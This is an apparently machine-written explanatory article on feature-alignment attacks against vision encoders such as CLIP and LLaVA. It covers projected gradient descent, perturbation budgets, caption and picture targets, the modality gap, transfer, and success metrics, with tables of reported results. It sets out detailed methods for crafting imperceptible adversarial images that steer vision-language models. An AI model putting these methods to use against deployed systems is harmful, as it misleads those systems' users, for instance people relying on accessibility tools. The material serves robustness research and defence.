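# Feature-alignment attacks on vision encoders: pulling image embeddings toward a target and away from the original

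## Image encoders, shared embeddings and adversarial images

A feature-alignment attack misleads a computer vision system by changing an image very slightly. The attacker chooses the change to affect the vision encoder, the neural network that turns pixels into numbers for the rest of the system. The change moves the encoder's output toward the numbers that represent another picture or caption, or away from those for the original image. To a person the image looks the same. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such methods as evasion, because the attacker alters the model's input and not the trained model. The altered input is called an "adversarial example". The attacks matter most for vision-language models, which take a picture and some text and reply in text, for instance by describing a photograph or answering a question about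 a chart. Such a model gets all its information about the picture from its vision encoder, and anyone can download many of these encoders for free.

A computer represents an image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore holds 150,528 numbers. The encoder condenses this grid into embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that reflect what the picture shows. Most current encoders are vision transformers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that a vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and maps each patch to a vector. It then passes the sequence of vectors through layers of self-attention, where each patch's vector takes in information from the others. The resulting vectors, one per patch, are called patch tokens. Many vision transformers also pass an extra vector,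 the class token, through the same layers to serve as a summary of the whole image.

### How CLIP puts pictures and captions in one space

Much of the research on these attacks starts from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first tried training a network to produce each caption word for word, but it learned slowly because people write so many different things next to the same kind of picture. They then switched to the easier task of picking out which whole caption belongs to a given image. On a simple baseline model, this made learning about four times as efficient.

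CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each ending in a linear map into a common space. This space has 512 dimensions in the smaller ViT-B/32 version and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). (ViT stands for vision transformer, and the last number is the side of a patch in pixels.) Each training step embeds a batch of N images and their N captions, then compares every image with every caption. This gives N matching pairs and N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch of 32,768, so each step included more than a billion mismatched pairs.

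The yardstick for the comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, a photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The caption "a dog on the grass" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the photograph is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The caption "a bedside lamp" has the embedding (0.8, −0.6), so its similarity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. An attacker who wants the photograph to pass for a lamp can change only its pixels, and must do so in a way that turns its embedding toward that of the lamp caption.

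All the vectors in this example have length 1, and CLIP rescales its embeddings to length 1 too. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos(a, b), which gives 0.08 for the dog caption and 2 for the lamp. Some papers describe attacks that minimize this distance, and others describe attacks that maximize cosine similarity. Both objectives have the same optimum when the vectors have length 1, but their optima can differ when the vectors haven't been rescaled.

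Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, and τ is the temperature, a number learned in training that sets how sharply small differences count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption among all the captions in the batch. A second loss does the same with images and captions exchanged, and CLIP's training minimises the average of the two.

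This loss depends on how far the true caption's similarity exceeds that of its rivals, so it can be low even when no similarity is close to 1. Radford and colleagues let the multiplier 1/τ grow to at most 100. At that limit, a caption with similarity 0.30 outweighs one with 0.25 by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced the AttackVLM attacks, Zhao, Pang and colleagues compared photographs with randomly chosen captions on CLIP ViT-B/32 and found an average similarity of 0.142. Pictures generated from those same captions reached only 0.313. A similarity of 0.3 between a picture and a caption is therefore a good match, unlike in the toy example. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap.

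### From the encoder to the answer

Vo finds that nearly all vision-language models have a visual encoder, a language model, and some mechanism that carries the encoder's output to the language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with about the simplest version of this design. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder turns the image into a grid of patch vectors. A projector, here a single matrix, maps each patch vector to a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model takes these new vectors, called visual tokens, together with the tokens of the user's question, and writes its answer from the combined sequence. Other designs use a more elaborate module in place of the matrix.

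*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a LLaVA model that divides each image into 576 patches. Its language model receives only the 576 resulting visual tokens and the text. If an attacker could alter a photograph of a dog until its patch vectors exactly matched those of a photograph of a lamp, the language model would respond to any question as if it had been shown the lamp. The attacker would not need to modify the language model or know which one it was.

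Real attacks move an image's embedding only part of the way to the target. Whether that changes the model's answer depends on how the projector and the language model respond to what remains of the original, and on which vectors the attacker has moved. CLIP's training compares one summary vector per image, while LLaVA passes on the patch vectors from near the encoder's last layer, so an attack on the summary vector can leave the patch vectors partly unchanged.

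Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training. They trained only the projector in the first stage, then the projector and the language model in the second. LLaVA's encoder therefore has the same weights as the public CLIP encoder, so anyone who has downloaded CLIP already has LLaVA's image encoder.

The encoder also holds a small share of a vision language model's parameters. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, counted parameters in four open models. The encoder's share was 1.6% in FastVLM (125 million of 7.8 billion), 10% in Phi-3.5-Vision, 14% in Granite-Vision and 18% in Qwen2.5-VL (670 million of 3.7 billion). A larger Qwen model with 72 billion parameters uses the same encoder, which makes up 0.9% of the total.

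These percentages bear on how much time and memory an attack needs, but they don't measure how much the encoder matters to the answer, since even a very small component can be the model's only source of information about the picture. The attacker finds a perturbation by computing gradients through whatever part of the model the objective covers, and an objective on the embedding covers only the encoder. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per adversarial image with the encoder, whereas optimising through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Memory use on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor fell from 44–47% of the total with the full model to 13–16% with the encoder.

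### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

A clean image is the unaltered original, and an adversarial image is the clean image plus a perturbation. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any single pixel value may change. Zhao and colleagues use 8 out of 255, which they describe as the most common setting in the literature. That is about 3% of the range, too little for most people to notice. But the limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture at once, each in whichever direction helps the attack.

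A larger budget makes the perturbation more visible, but past some point it adds little to the attack's effect. In an example from the same paper, LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, rose from 0.013 at a budget of 2 to 0.054 at 8 and 0.158 at 64, while the effect on the victim model's output levelled off. Comparing budgets across papers can require a conversion, because some papers put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. Zini and colleagues test 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on the smaller scale, which are roughly 13, 26 and 51 out of 255, all well above the usual 8.

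The standard way of finding a perturbation inside the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it in a form that amounts to

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ)) )

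Here xₜ is the image after t steps and L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a target embedding. The procedure starts from the clean image or a random point within the budget. At each step, it runs the current image through the encoder, computes L, and uses backpropagation to find the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which L would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry. It raises a pixel value by the step size α if the sign is positive and lowers it by α if the sign is negative.

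The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel value was 120 in the clean image and the budget is 8, it may lie anywhere from 112 to 128, so a step that would take it to 130 is cut back to 128. The attack feeds the new image into the encoder and repeats the cycle; Zhao and colleagues run 100 rounds. When the attacker wants to shrink L, as with a distance, the plus sign becomes a minus. A single round with a step equal to the budget is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. Zini and colleagues say they use its iterative version, but the algorithm they print moves along the gradient itself, not its sign.

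Anyone who tests a model with PGD needs to know how close it gets to the worst possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar. They therefore conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better. They ran these tests on classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, with a loss on the class label. With an objective on the embeddings of a large encoder, the results may well vary more from one starting point to another.

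PGD works with any loss L that has a gradient. Most early work on adversarial images used a loss on the class label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, instead used a loss on the network's internal activations, and the attacks on CLIP descend from this method. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, picked a layer, and used L-BFGS rather than PGD to search for the image whose activations at that layor were closest to the guide's in Euclidean distance, while keeping every pixel value within a fixed bound of the source, usually 10 out of 255. Caffenet, a well-known image classifier of the time, put 95% of the resulting images in the guide's class and none in the source's, though the optimisation used no labels. The altered activations also lay among those of natural images near the guide's. A linear approximation of the network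 did not reproduce the effect, and the attack worked even on networks with random weights, which led Sabour and colleagues to suspect the architecture more than the training data. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extended the method to allow any vector as the target, not only one produced by a real image, and *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) applied the guide-image approach to networks that predict which part of a scene draws the eye. When CLIP's image encoder replaces the classifier, the guide image becomes the target picture of an image-to-image loss. The networks in these earlier attacks took only images, but CLIP also has a text encoder that maps into the same space, so a caption can serve as the target too.

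### Goals and access

In their threat model, Zhao and colleagues specify what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The attacker may change the image only within a perturbation budget and may not change the text of the question.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce an answer the attacker chose beforehand. If the attacker wants a picture of a tank to be labeled an ambulance, for example, the label "tractor" counts as a failure. In the embedding space, an untargeted attack can move the image's embedding away from the original in any direction, whereas a targeted attack must bring it close to a particular point. The untargeted goal should therefore be much easier, and the success rates in Zini and colleagues' tests support this.

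Attacks are usually described as white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows about the system. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and says the main reason to study such a strong assumption is to test the system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and receive outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. Papers do not always follow these definitions. Zini and colleagues call their setting white-box because the attacker has full access to the vision encoder, but it would be gray-box under NIST's definitions because the attacker needs nothing from the language model.

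An attacker without access to a model's weights can still compute the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the model under test, called the victim. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a victim whose weights were not used to compute it. Zhao and colleagues computed their images on encoders such as CLIP and BLIP and tested them on six vision-language models. They note that such attacks depend heavily on how similar the surrogate and victim are. Sabour and colleagues had earlier found that other classifiers misclassified, on average, 54% of the images made for one classifier, but usually did not assign them the guide's class.

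An attack with white-box access to the encoder can easily be mistaken for a transfer attack. The original LLaVA uses the public CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, with identical weights, so a perturbation that is computed on CLIP and succeeds against LLaVA is evidence about white-box access. It looks like transfer because the two models have different names and only LLaVA writes text. Zini and colleagues argue that their attack is realistic because an attacker can work on a known open model and then target any system that shares its encoder. They leave transfer between different architectures to future work. It is therefore worth checking which encoder the victim contains when a paper reports transfer.

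### Measuring success

Papers on these attacks report numbers of three sorts, two of which often go by the same name, "CLIP score".

Image-caption similarity is the cosine similarity between an image embedding and a caption embedding, as in the values of 0.142 and 0.313 above. Computing it takes little compute and no language model. When the encoder used to compute it is also the surrogate, and the caption is the attacker's target, the attack directly raises this similarity or something close to it. A high value then shows that the optimisation worked, but not what text a victim model will generate.

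Response similarity measures how closely the victim model's text matches the target caption. Zhao and colleagues asked each victim that takes an instruction "what is the content of this image?", embedded its reply and the target caption with five CLIP text encoders, and averaged the five similarities. The measure reflects what the victim wrote, but even unrelated texts score high. Zhao and colleagues paired photographs with target captions at random, so replies to the clean images should have been unrelated to the targets, yet their average similarity ranged from 0.388 for LLaVA to 0.461 for Img2Prompt. Presumably text encoders give any two short English descriptions of a scene fairly similar embeddings.

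A score of 0.45 after an attack would be a gain of about 0.06 on LLaVA but no gain on BLIP, where the clean images already score 0.450. The clean score also depends on the text encoder. It ranges from 0.281 to 0.350 with ViT-L/14 and from 0.437 to 0.515 with ViT-B/32, so changing the encoder can shift the score more than a weak attack does. The useful measure is the difference from the clean score for the same victim model and text encoder.

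The remaining measure is the success rate, the share of attacks that a judge, usually another language model, marks as successful. Zini and colleagues had each victim model describe the image in one sentence, then gave pairs of descriptions to a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, which could answer only true or false. For targeted attacks, the question was whether the description of the adversarial image matched that of the target image in meaning, and the success rate was the share of true answers. For untargeted attacks, the question was whether it differed from the description of the original image.

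A rate like this is easier to interpret than a similarity of 0.45, but it depends on how strict the judge is, which depends largely on the wording of its instructions. The targeted prompt requires the same "main idea, object, or action", and the untargeted prompt requires a different one. "A dog asleep on a lawn" and "a dog catching a ball" share an object but differ in the action, so a judge that follows its instructions could count the pair as a success under either prompt. Success rates from two papers are comparable only if the judges and their prompts are roughly alike.

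## Pulling an image toward a target caption

The most direct targeted attack on a CLIP-style encoder aims at the words that the attacker wants the victim to write. The attacker embeds this target caption with the surrogate's text encoder, then looks for a perturbation that turns the image's embedding toward it. Zhao and colleagues call the method MF-it, for matching image-text features. It solves

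maximise f(x)ᵀ g(c) subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, c the target caption, x₀ the clean image and x the adversarial image. The constraint is the perturbation budget: the double bars with the ∞ sign denote the largest change to any single pixel value. The product f(x)ᵀ g(c) is the image-to-text loss, which the attacker raises despite its name. It equals the cosine similarity when both embeddings have length 1.

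The image and text encoders must map into the same space, so the surrogate has to be a model like CLIP. Encoders such as DINO, which learn from images alone, have no text encoder to embed the target caption. The caption's embedding doesn't depend on the pixels, so the attacker computes it once as a fixed vector t and backpropagates only through the image encoder.

### How the gradient changes the pixels

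By the chain rule, the gradient of f(x)ᵀt with respect to the image is Jᵀt, where J is the Jacobian of f. J has one row for each embedding dimension and one column for each pixel value, so it is 512 by 150,528 for CLIP ViT-B/32. Each column shows how the embedding moves when one pixel value rises slightly. The dot product of that column with t is the rate at which raising the pixel value moves the embedding toward the caption, and PGD uses the signs of these rates to choose its steps.

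A change too faint to see can turn the embedding a long way because it combines the small effects of many pixel values. On this encoder, Zhao and colleagues raised the similarity by about 0.43 with a budget of 8. If the effects simply added up, each step of one pixel value would need to contribute only about 0.00000036 on average. This is only a rough guide, because real encoders are not linear.

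The formula doesn't measure what the picture looks like. If the caption is "a bedside lamp", drawing a lamp would raise the similarity, but so might a faint texture spread over the whole image, and the gradient points toward whichever change raises it fastest. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran the same optimisation with no perturbation budget, starting from a noisy grey image. The result was mostly noise on standard CLIP models, but had clearly recognisable features of the caption's subject on CLIP models fine-tuned to resist adversarial perturbations. The objective was identical, so the noise comes from the standard encoder's sensitivity to patterns that mean nothing to people. Zhao and colleagues magnified the perturbations from successful targeted attacks tenfold, and neither they nor a captioning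 model found any sign of the target in them.

### A closer match than a real picture

Zhao and colleagues tested the loss on 50,000 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They drew target captions at random from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For comparison, they also generated a picture from each caption with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The table gives the average image-caption similarity on five surrogates: two versions of CLIP and three other models trained on images and text together.

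| Surrogate | Clean image | Picture generated from the caption | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.576 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.451 |

Each adversarial image took less than a second to compute. On every surrogate, it matched the caption far better than a generated picture of what the caption describes. On CLIP ViT-B/32, an unrelated photograph is about 82 degrees from the caption, the generated picture about 72 degrees, and the adversarial image about 55 degrees. The attack therefore reduces the angle to the caption by nearly three times as much as changing the picture's subject to match it.

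Real pictures score about the same as the generated ones, which might be poor illustrations. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared ten famous paintings with their titles on a larger CLIP model and found similarities between 0.27 and 0.33.

Because of this overshoot, an image search that ranks pictures by similarity to a query would place the adversarial image above genuine pictures of the subject. At CLIP's maximum multiplier of 100, a similarity of 0.570 outweighs one of 0.313 by a factor of about 10¹¹. But a person still sees the original scene in the adversarial image, so its higher similarity must come from some property that real pictures of the subject lack. The layout of CLIP's embedding space suggests what this property is.

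### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the standard account of this layout in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions with CLIP, averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately, and defined the modality gap as the difference between the two averages. The gap's length was 0.82, which is large given that every embedding has length 1.

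The embeddings of each kind also crowd into a narrow cone. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between pairs of outputs from CLIP's vision transformer and 0.51 between outputs from its text transformer. Even the lowest similarity among thousands of embeddings was above zero. So two unrelated photographs are typically closer to each other than a photograph is to its own caption, at about 0.3. The length of the gap points the same way. Multiplying out the square of the difference between the averages gives, almost exactly,

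0.82² ≈ S(image, image) + S(text, text) − 2 S(image, text)

where each S is the average similarity over all pairs of that type. The left side is 0.67, so similarities within a modality exceed those across modalities by about 0.34 on average.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes, the first of which is present before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.99. Each random initialisation produces a different cone, so the outputs of CLIP's two encoders start out apart, even when the inputs are pure noise.

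The second cause is the contrastive loss. Adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the loss, so moving the two groups of embeddings closer together doesn't necessarily lower it. When Liang and colleagues manually shifted the groups toward each other, the loss rose at CLIP's learned temperature of 1/100 but fell at higher temperatures. They also trained a small CLIP model after nearly removing the gap from its initial embeddings. The gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training, while a model trained from the usual random start ended with a gap of 1.30.

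Other researchers dispute the causes. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removes the factors earlier work had blamed, including the separate starting cones. The gap still appeared, so the paper attributes it to contrastive training and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and captions that omit much of what an image shows. The gap's existence is undisputed, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as common in CLIP-style models.

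For the attack, the consequence follows from splitting the target embedding into two parts, t = m + r. Here m is the average of all caption embeddings and r is what distinguishes this caption from the rest. The image-to-text loss then splits as well:

f(x)ᵀt = f(x)ᵀm + f(x)ᵀr

The first term is the same for every caption. An attack can raise it by moving the image toward the text region in general, which increases the image's similarity to every caption equally. Only the second term affects which caption CLIP ranks first for a given image. The gradient and the reported similarity of 0.570 both combine the two terms. Zhao and colleagues give only the similarity to the target caption, so their figures don't show how much of the overshoot is specific to that caption.

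### Targets in other modalities

Zhang, Jha and colleagues extended the method beyond captions in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024). They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which map images, text and sound into one space; ImageBind also accepts thermal images. The attacker perturbs an image or a recording until its embedding is close to that of any chosen input in another modality. The attack uses PGD to minimise one minus the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which for an image and a caption amounts to the image-to-text loss.

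The experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs, each paired with a random label turned into a short caption. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.29 between a photograph and its own label and 0.09 between a photograph and its random target. A perturbation of 1 out of 255 raised the similarity to the target to 0.57, and the model then ranked the target first among the labels for 93% of the images. With a budget of 8 the similarity was 0.92, with 16 it was 0.96, and the target ranked first for every image in both cases. A shift toward text in general can't change which label comes first, so these results mean that the attack also moves images toward the particular target.

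The 0.92 at a budget of 8 is much higher than the 0.570 that Zhao and colleagues reached on CLIP with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 rounds of optimisation instead of 100 and attacked a different encoder, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the extra rounds, but 0.570 is not the limit for this budget. If ImageBind's captions are about as similar to one another as CLIP's, a photograph at 0.92 is closer to the target caption than most other captions are.

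Overshoot matters more for some uses of an embedding than for others. In a separate attack that used no gradients, Zhang and colleagues stopped as soon as the similarity was high enough to fool classification. An average similarity of 0.26, slightly below that of a genuine pair, fooled ImageBind's classification 98% of the time. But when a diffusion model generated new pictures from the same embeddings, almost none showed the target. At a similarity of 0.37, 38% did. With the full gradient attack and a budget of 16, 64% did, compared with 42% of pictures generated from clean images that showed the right subject. A classifier is fooled once the target scores higher than the other labels, but a generator has to build a whole picture from the vector. A language model that describes an image is probably more like the generator, although it usually receives patch tokens instead of this summary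 vector.

The attack also works between modalities that were never paired in training. ImageBind's training data did not pair sound with text, but pairing each with images made the two comparable. A small perturbation raised the similarity of recordings to random text labels from 0.01 to 0.78, and the model then ranked the target label first every time. Thermal images were harder to align with their targets. At a budget of 8, their similarity to the target reached only 0.28, though this was enough to swap "person" and "street" in every test image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thermal images start further from their targets and have fewer values to change, because they have one channel instead of three.

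An attacker can therefore choose a target in a form that the victim application doesn't accept as input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that turns images into spoken descriptions. The tool takes no text from the user, but an attacker could still influence the speech by aligning an image with a written sentence.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) presents a later defence designed specifically for these attacks. It passes a suspect input through a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. The defence draws several rebuilt versions and combines the outcomes by consensus. On ImageBind, this cut the attack's success rate to near zero and improved the alignment of clean inputs.

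### Outside the region of natural images

The modality gap may explain the overshoot, and possibly a weakness of the image-to-text loss. Natural images have a similarity of about 0.3 to captions that fit them, so an image at 0.57 must have an embedding outside the region that natural images occupy. Two encoders tend to agree about natural images because both respond to what the pictures show. This reason for agreement doesn't apply to movement across the gap, which doesn't correspond to anything in a picture. If each model's gap also depends partly on its random starting weights, as Liang and colleagues argue, agreement is even less likely. A perturbation that uses much of its budget to cross the gap might then work very well on the surrogate but poorly on other models.

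Freiberger and colleagues tested the first half of this argument. They looked for single images that match many captions by raising the lowest similarity across a set of captions. For the ten painting titles, an image optimised without a budget reached 0.54 to 0.55 on every title. Another image, made from an existing picture using PGD with a budget of 15, reached 0.45 to 0.49. Both images scored higher on each title than the painting it belongs to. The same method produced high-scoring images on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models.

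The PGD images looked much like the originals, yet in one case the similarity between the adversarial image's embedding and the original's was only 0.29. Liang and colleagues found a much higher average similarity, 0.47, between CLIP's embeddings of different photographs. The comparison is rough because the figures may come from different versions of CLIP, but it suggests that the adversarial image's embedding was outside the cone where image embeddings normally lie.

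Freiberger and colleagues then narrowed the gap by moving the image and text embeddings toward each other by a quarter of the gap each, an amount chosen to preserve CLIP's accuracy. A PGD image aimed at 25 ImageNet classes scored higher than 99.8% of the real images in those classes before the change, and higher than 1.9% afterwards. This drop overstates the protection, because the attacker had optimised the image for the original embeddings. A new image optimised for the altered model scored higher than 44.6% of the real images. Narrowing the gap therefore weakened the attack considerably without stopping it, which is good evidence that the gap contributes to the overshoot.

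Another result from Freiberger and colleagues fits the split between m and r. The PGD image aimed at 25 classes also scored higher than 89% of real images, on average, across the other 975 classes. They attribute this to related meanings among the labels, and images aimed at half the terms for dogs or vegetables did score nearly as well on the other half. But moving an image's embedding into the text region would also raise its similarity to every label, which probably explains some of the effect.

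These experiments concern images that match many captions on the model under attack. An attack on a single caption needs a smaller budget. Zhao and colleagues reached 0.570 with a budget of 8, whereas Freiberger and colleagues got poor results with budgets of 10 or below. The experiments also don't settle the second half of the argument, that other models need not agree.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial images computed on one model also work against others. With a budget of 16, images computed on the vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, succeeded against ImageBind every time, but only 1% succeeded against AudioCLIP, which is built on a ResNet. Images computed on OpenCLIP's ResNet succeeded against AudioCLIP 88% of the time and never against ImageBind. ImageBind's image encoder started from CLIP's weights, so the attacks that always succeeded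 against it probably had close to white-box access. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that had stayed close to CLIP, and attacks on the final version failed.

This pattern follows from the argument, but it would also appear if different architectures were sensitive to different textures and the gap played no role. The tests varied the encoder and kept the type of target the same, so they can't separate the two causes. When Zhang and colleagues optimised a single perturbation on both OpenCLIP models together, it succeeded against ImageBind 100% of the time and against AudioCLIP 90%, with high similarity in both spaces. This limits the argument, because it shows that some patterns cross the gap in several encoders at once, even if an attack on one encoder isn't optimised to find them.

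Zhao and colleagues found that the image-to-text loss transfers worse than a loss with an image as its target. They interpret this as overfitting to the surrogate's cross-modal similarity. The gap would be a specific way for this overfitting to occur, but they did not test for it.

### Captions as bags of words

Zhao and colleagues doubted caption targets for a different reason. They cite earlier research that suggests models like CLIP treat a caption as a bag of words, an unordered set of concepts. If so, the target embedding would represent the caption's meaning poorly, and closeness to it would not guarantee the intended scene.

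In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) reproduced the behaviour and looked for its source. They showed CLIP scenes with two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle, along with the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. On three sets of synthetic images, CLIP chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. On real photographs, it chose the correct caption 80% of the time when the wrong one had a word replaced, but only 62% when the wrong one had words swapped around.

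The embeddings still contained the information, however. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them to name the colour of a given object. On scenes of coloured shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image embedding and 100% from the caption embedding, compared with 12% for guessing. The failure arises when CLIP compares the two embeddings. Multiplying the caption embeddings by a single learned matrix, with both encoders unchanged, raised accuracy on swapped captions for these scenes from 58% to 95%.

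A caption target thus specifies the objects in a scene much better than their arrangement. Raising an image's similarity to "a red cube and a blue sphere" raises its similarity to "a blue cube and a red sphere" by nearly as much. The victim model might then name the right objects in the wrong relations, which would lower its response similarity somewhat. Its answer should still contain many of the target's words, though, so this explanation has trouble with answers that contain nothing of the target. It also doesn't explain the overshoot, since a genuine picture of the scene contains the same objects and still scores only about 0.3.

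The two explanations are compatible but rest on different evidence. Freiberger and colleagues tested directly whether the modality gap causes vulnerability by narrowing it and repeating the attack, though only on the model under attack and with many captions at once. Koishigarina and colleagues tested how CLIP matches captions to clean images but ran no attacks, and Zhao and colleagues cite the bag-of-words research as a motive without testing it. An attacker could test the bag-of-words explanation directly by using the learned matrix to transform the caption embedding, aiming at the result, and checking whether victims then describe the right arrangement more often. Aiming at a picture of the target scene would avoid both problems, because its embedding already lies among those of natural images and contains the arrangement of the objects.

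## Pulling an image toward a target picture

An attacker can also aim at a picture of the scene that the victim should describe. The image-to-image loss is the similarity between the adversarial image's embedding and the embedding of this target picture, with the same image encoder producing both. Zhao and colleagues call the method MF-ii, for matching image-image features. It solves

maximise f(x)ᵀ f(y) subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

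where y is the target picture and the other symbols mean the same as in the image-to-text loss. The embedding of y stays fixed, so PGD runs as it does with a caption and takes practically the same time.

This loss needs no text encoder, so image-only encoders such as DINO can serve as surrogates. A target picture also gives the attacker more to match than a caption's single embedding, because it has patch tokens as well as a summary vector. Models like LLaVA take the patch tokens as input.

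The loss also has a different geometry, because both embeddings lie on the same side of the modality gap. Suppose f(y) = m′ + r′, where m′ is the average of all image embeddings and r′ is what distinguishes this picture. The average similarity between two images equals the squared length of m′, which is about 0.47 on the CLIP model that Liang and colleagues measured, so a typical clean image starts with about that similarity to any target picture. If the attack reached the target exactly, the similarity would be 1 and m′ would still account for about 0.47 of it, so nearly all of the gain has to come from r′, unlike with the image-to-text loss. r′ includes everything distinctive about the picture, such as its lighting, viewpoint and background, whether or not the attacker cares about them.

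### Finding a target picture

Zhao and colleagues start from a target caption and generate an image of it with a text-to-image model, because it is hard to find a photograph that fits an arbitrary sentence. They used Stable Diffusion for their main experiments. The attack needs only the finished image, not the generator's gradients, so a closed generator would also work.

Some captions include details that no picture can show. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to reduce each caption to its visible content. In one example, a girl is taking a tennis lesson "to learn how to play", and GPT-4 removes the quoted phrase.

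The target can also be an existing photograph. Zini and colleagues paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with another chosen at random. Using an existing photograph avoids errors by the generator but leaves the attacker without a target caption.

A single picture shows only one version of the target. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, argue that this makes the attack too dependent on one example. They generate a pool of pictures from the caption, keep those that the surrogate rates most similar to it, and maximise a weighted sum of the similarities to them:

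Σₖ wₖ cos(f(x), f(yₖ))

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and are larger for pictures closer to the caption. When all embeddings have length 1, the sum equals f(x)ᵀt with t = Σₖ wₖ f(yₖ), so the attack still aims at one vector, the weighted average of the pictures' embeddings. Averaging preserves what the pictures have in common and weakens what differs, such as a brass lamp in one and a red lamp in another. Wang and colleagues also keep the image-to-text loss and match the encoder's intermediate layers, so the results of their full method don't come from the additional pictures alone.

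### Caption and picture targets on six victims

Zhao and colleagues tested both losses on their six victims with a budget of 8. The table gives the average response similarity.

| Victim | Clean image | Caption target | Picture target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
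| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

The picture target scores higher on every victim, but its lead varies widely. Both targets work on UniDiffuser, a model that generates images as well as text. On MiniGPT-4, the picture target raises the similarity by 0.105 over the clean image, four times as much as the caption target. Neither target has much effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. On LLaVA the two are effectively tied, with the caption target slightly ahead on two of the five text encoders.

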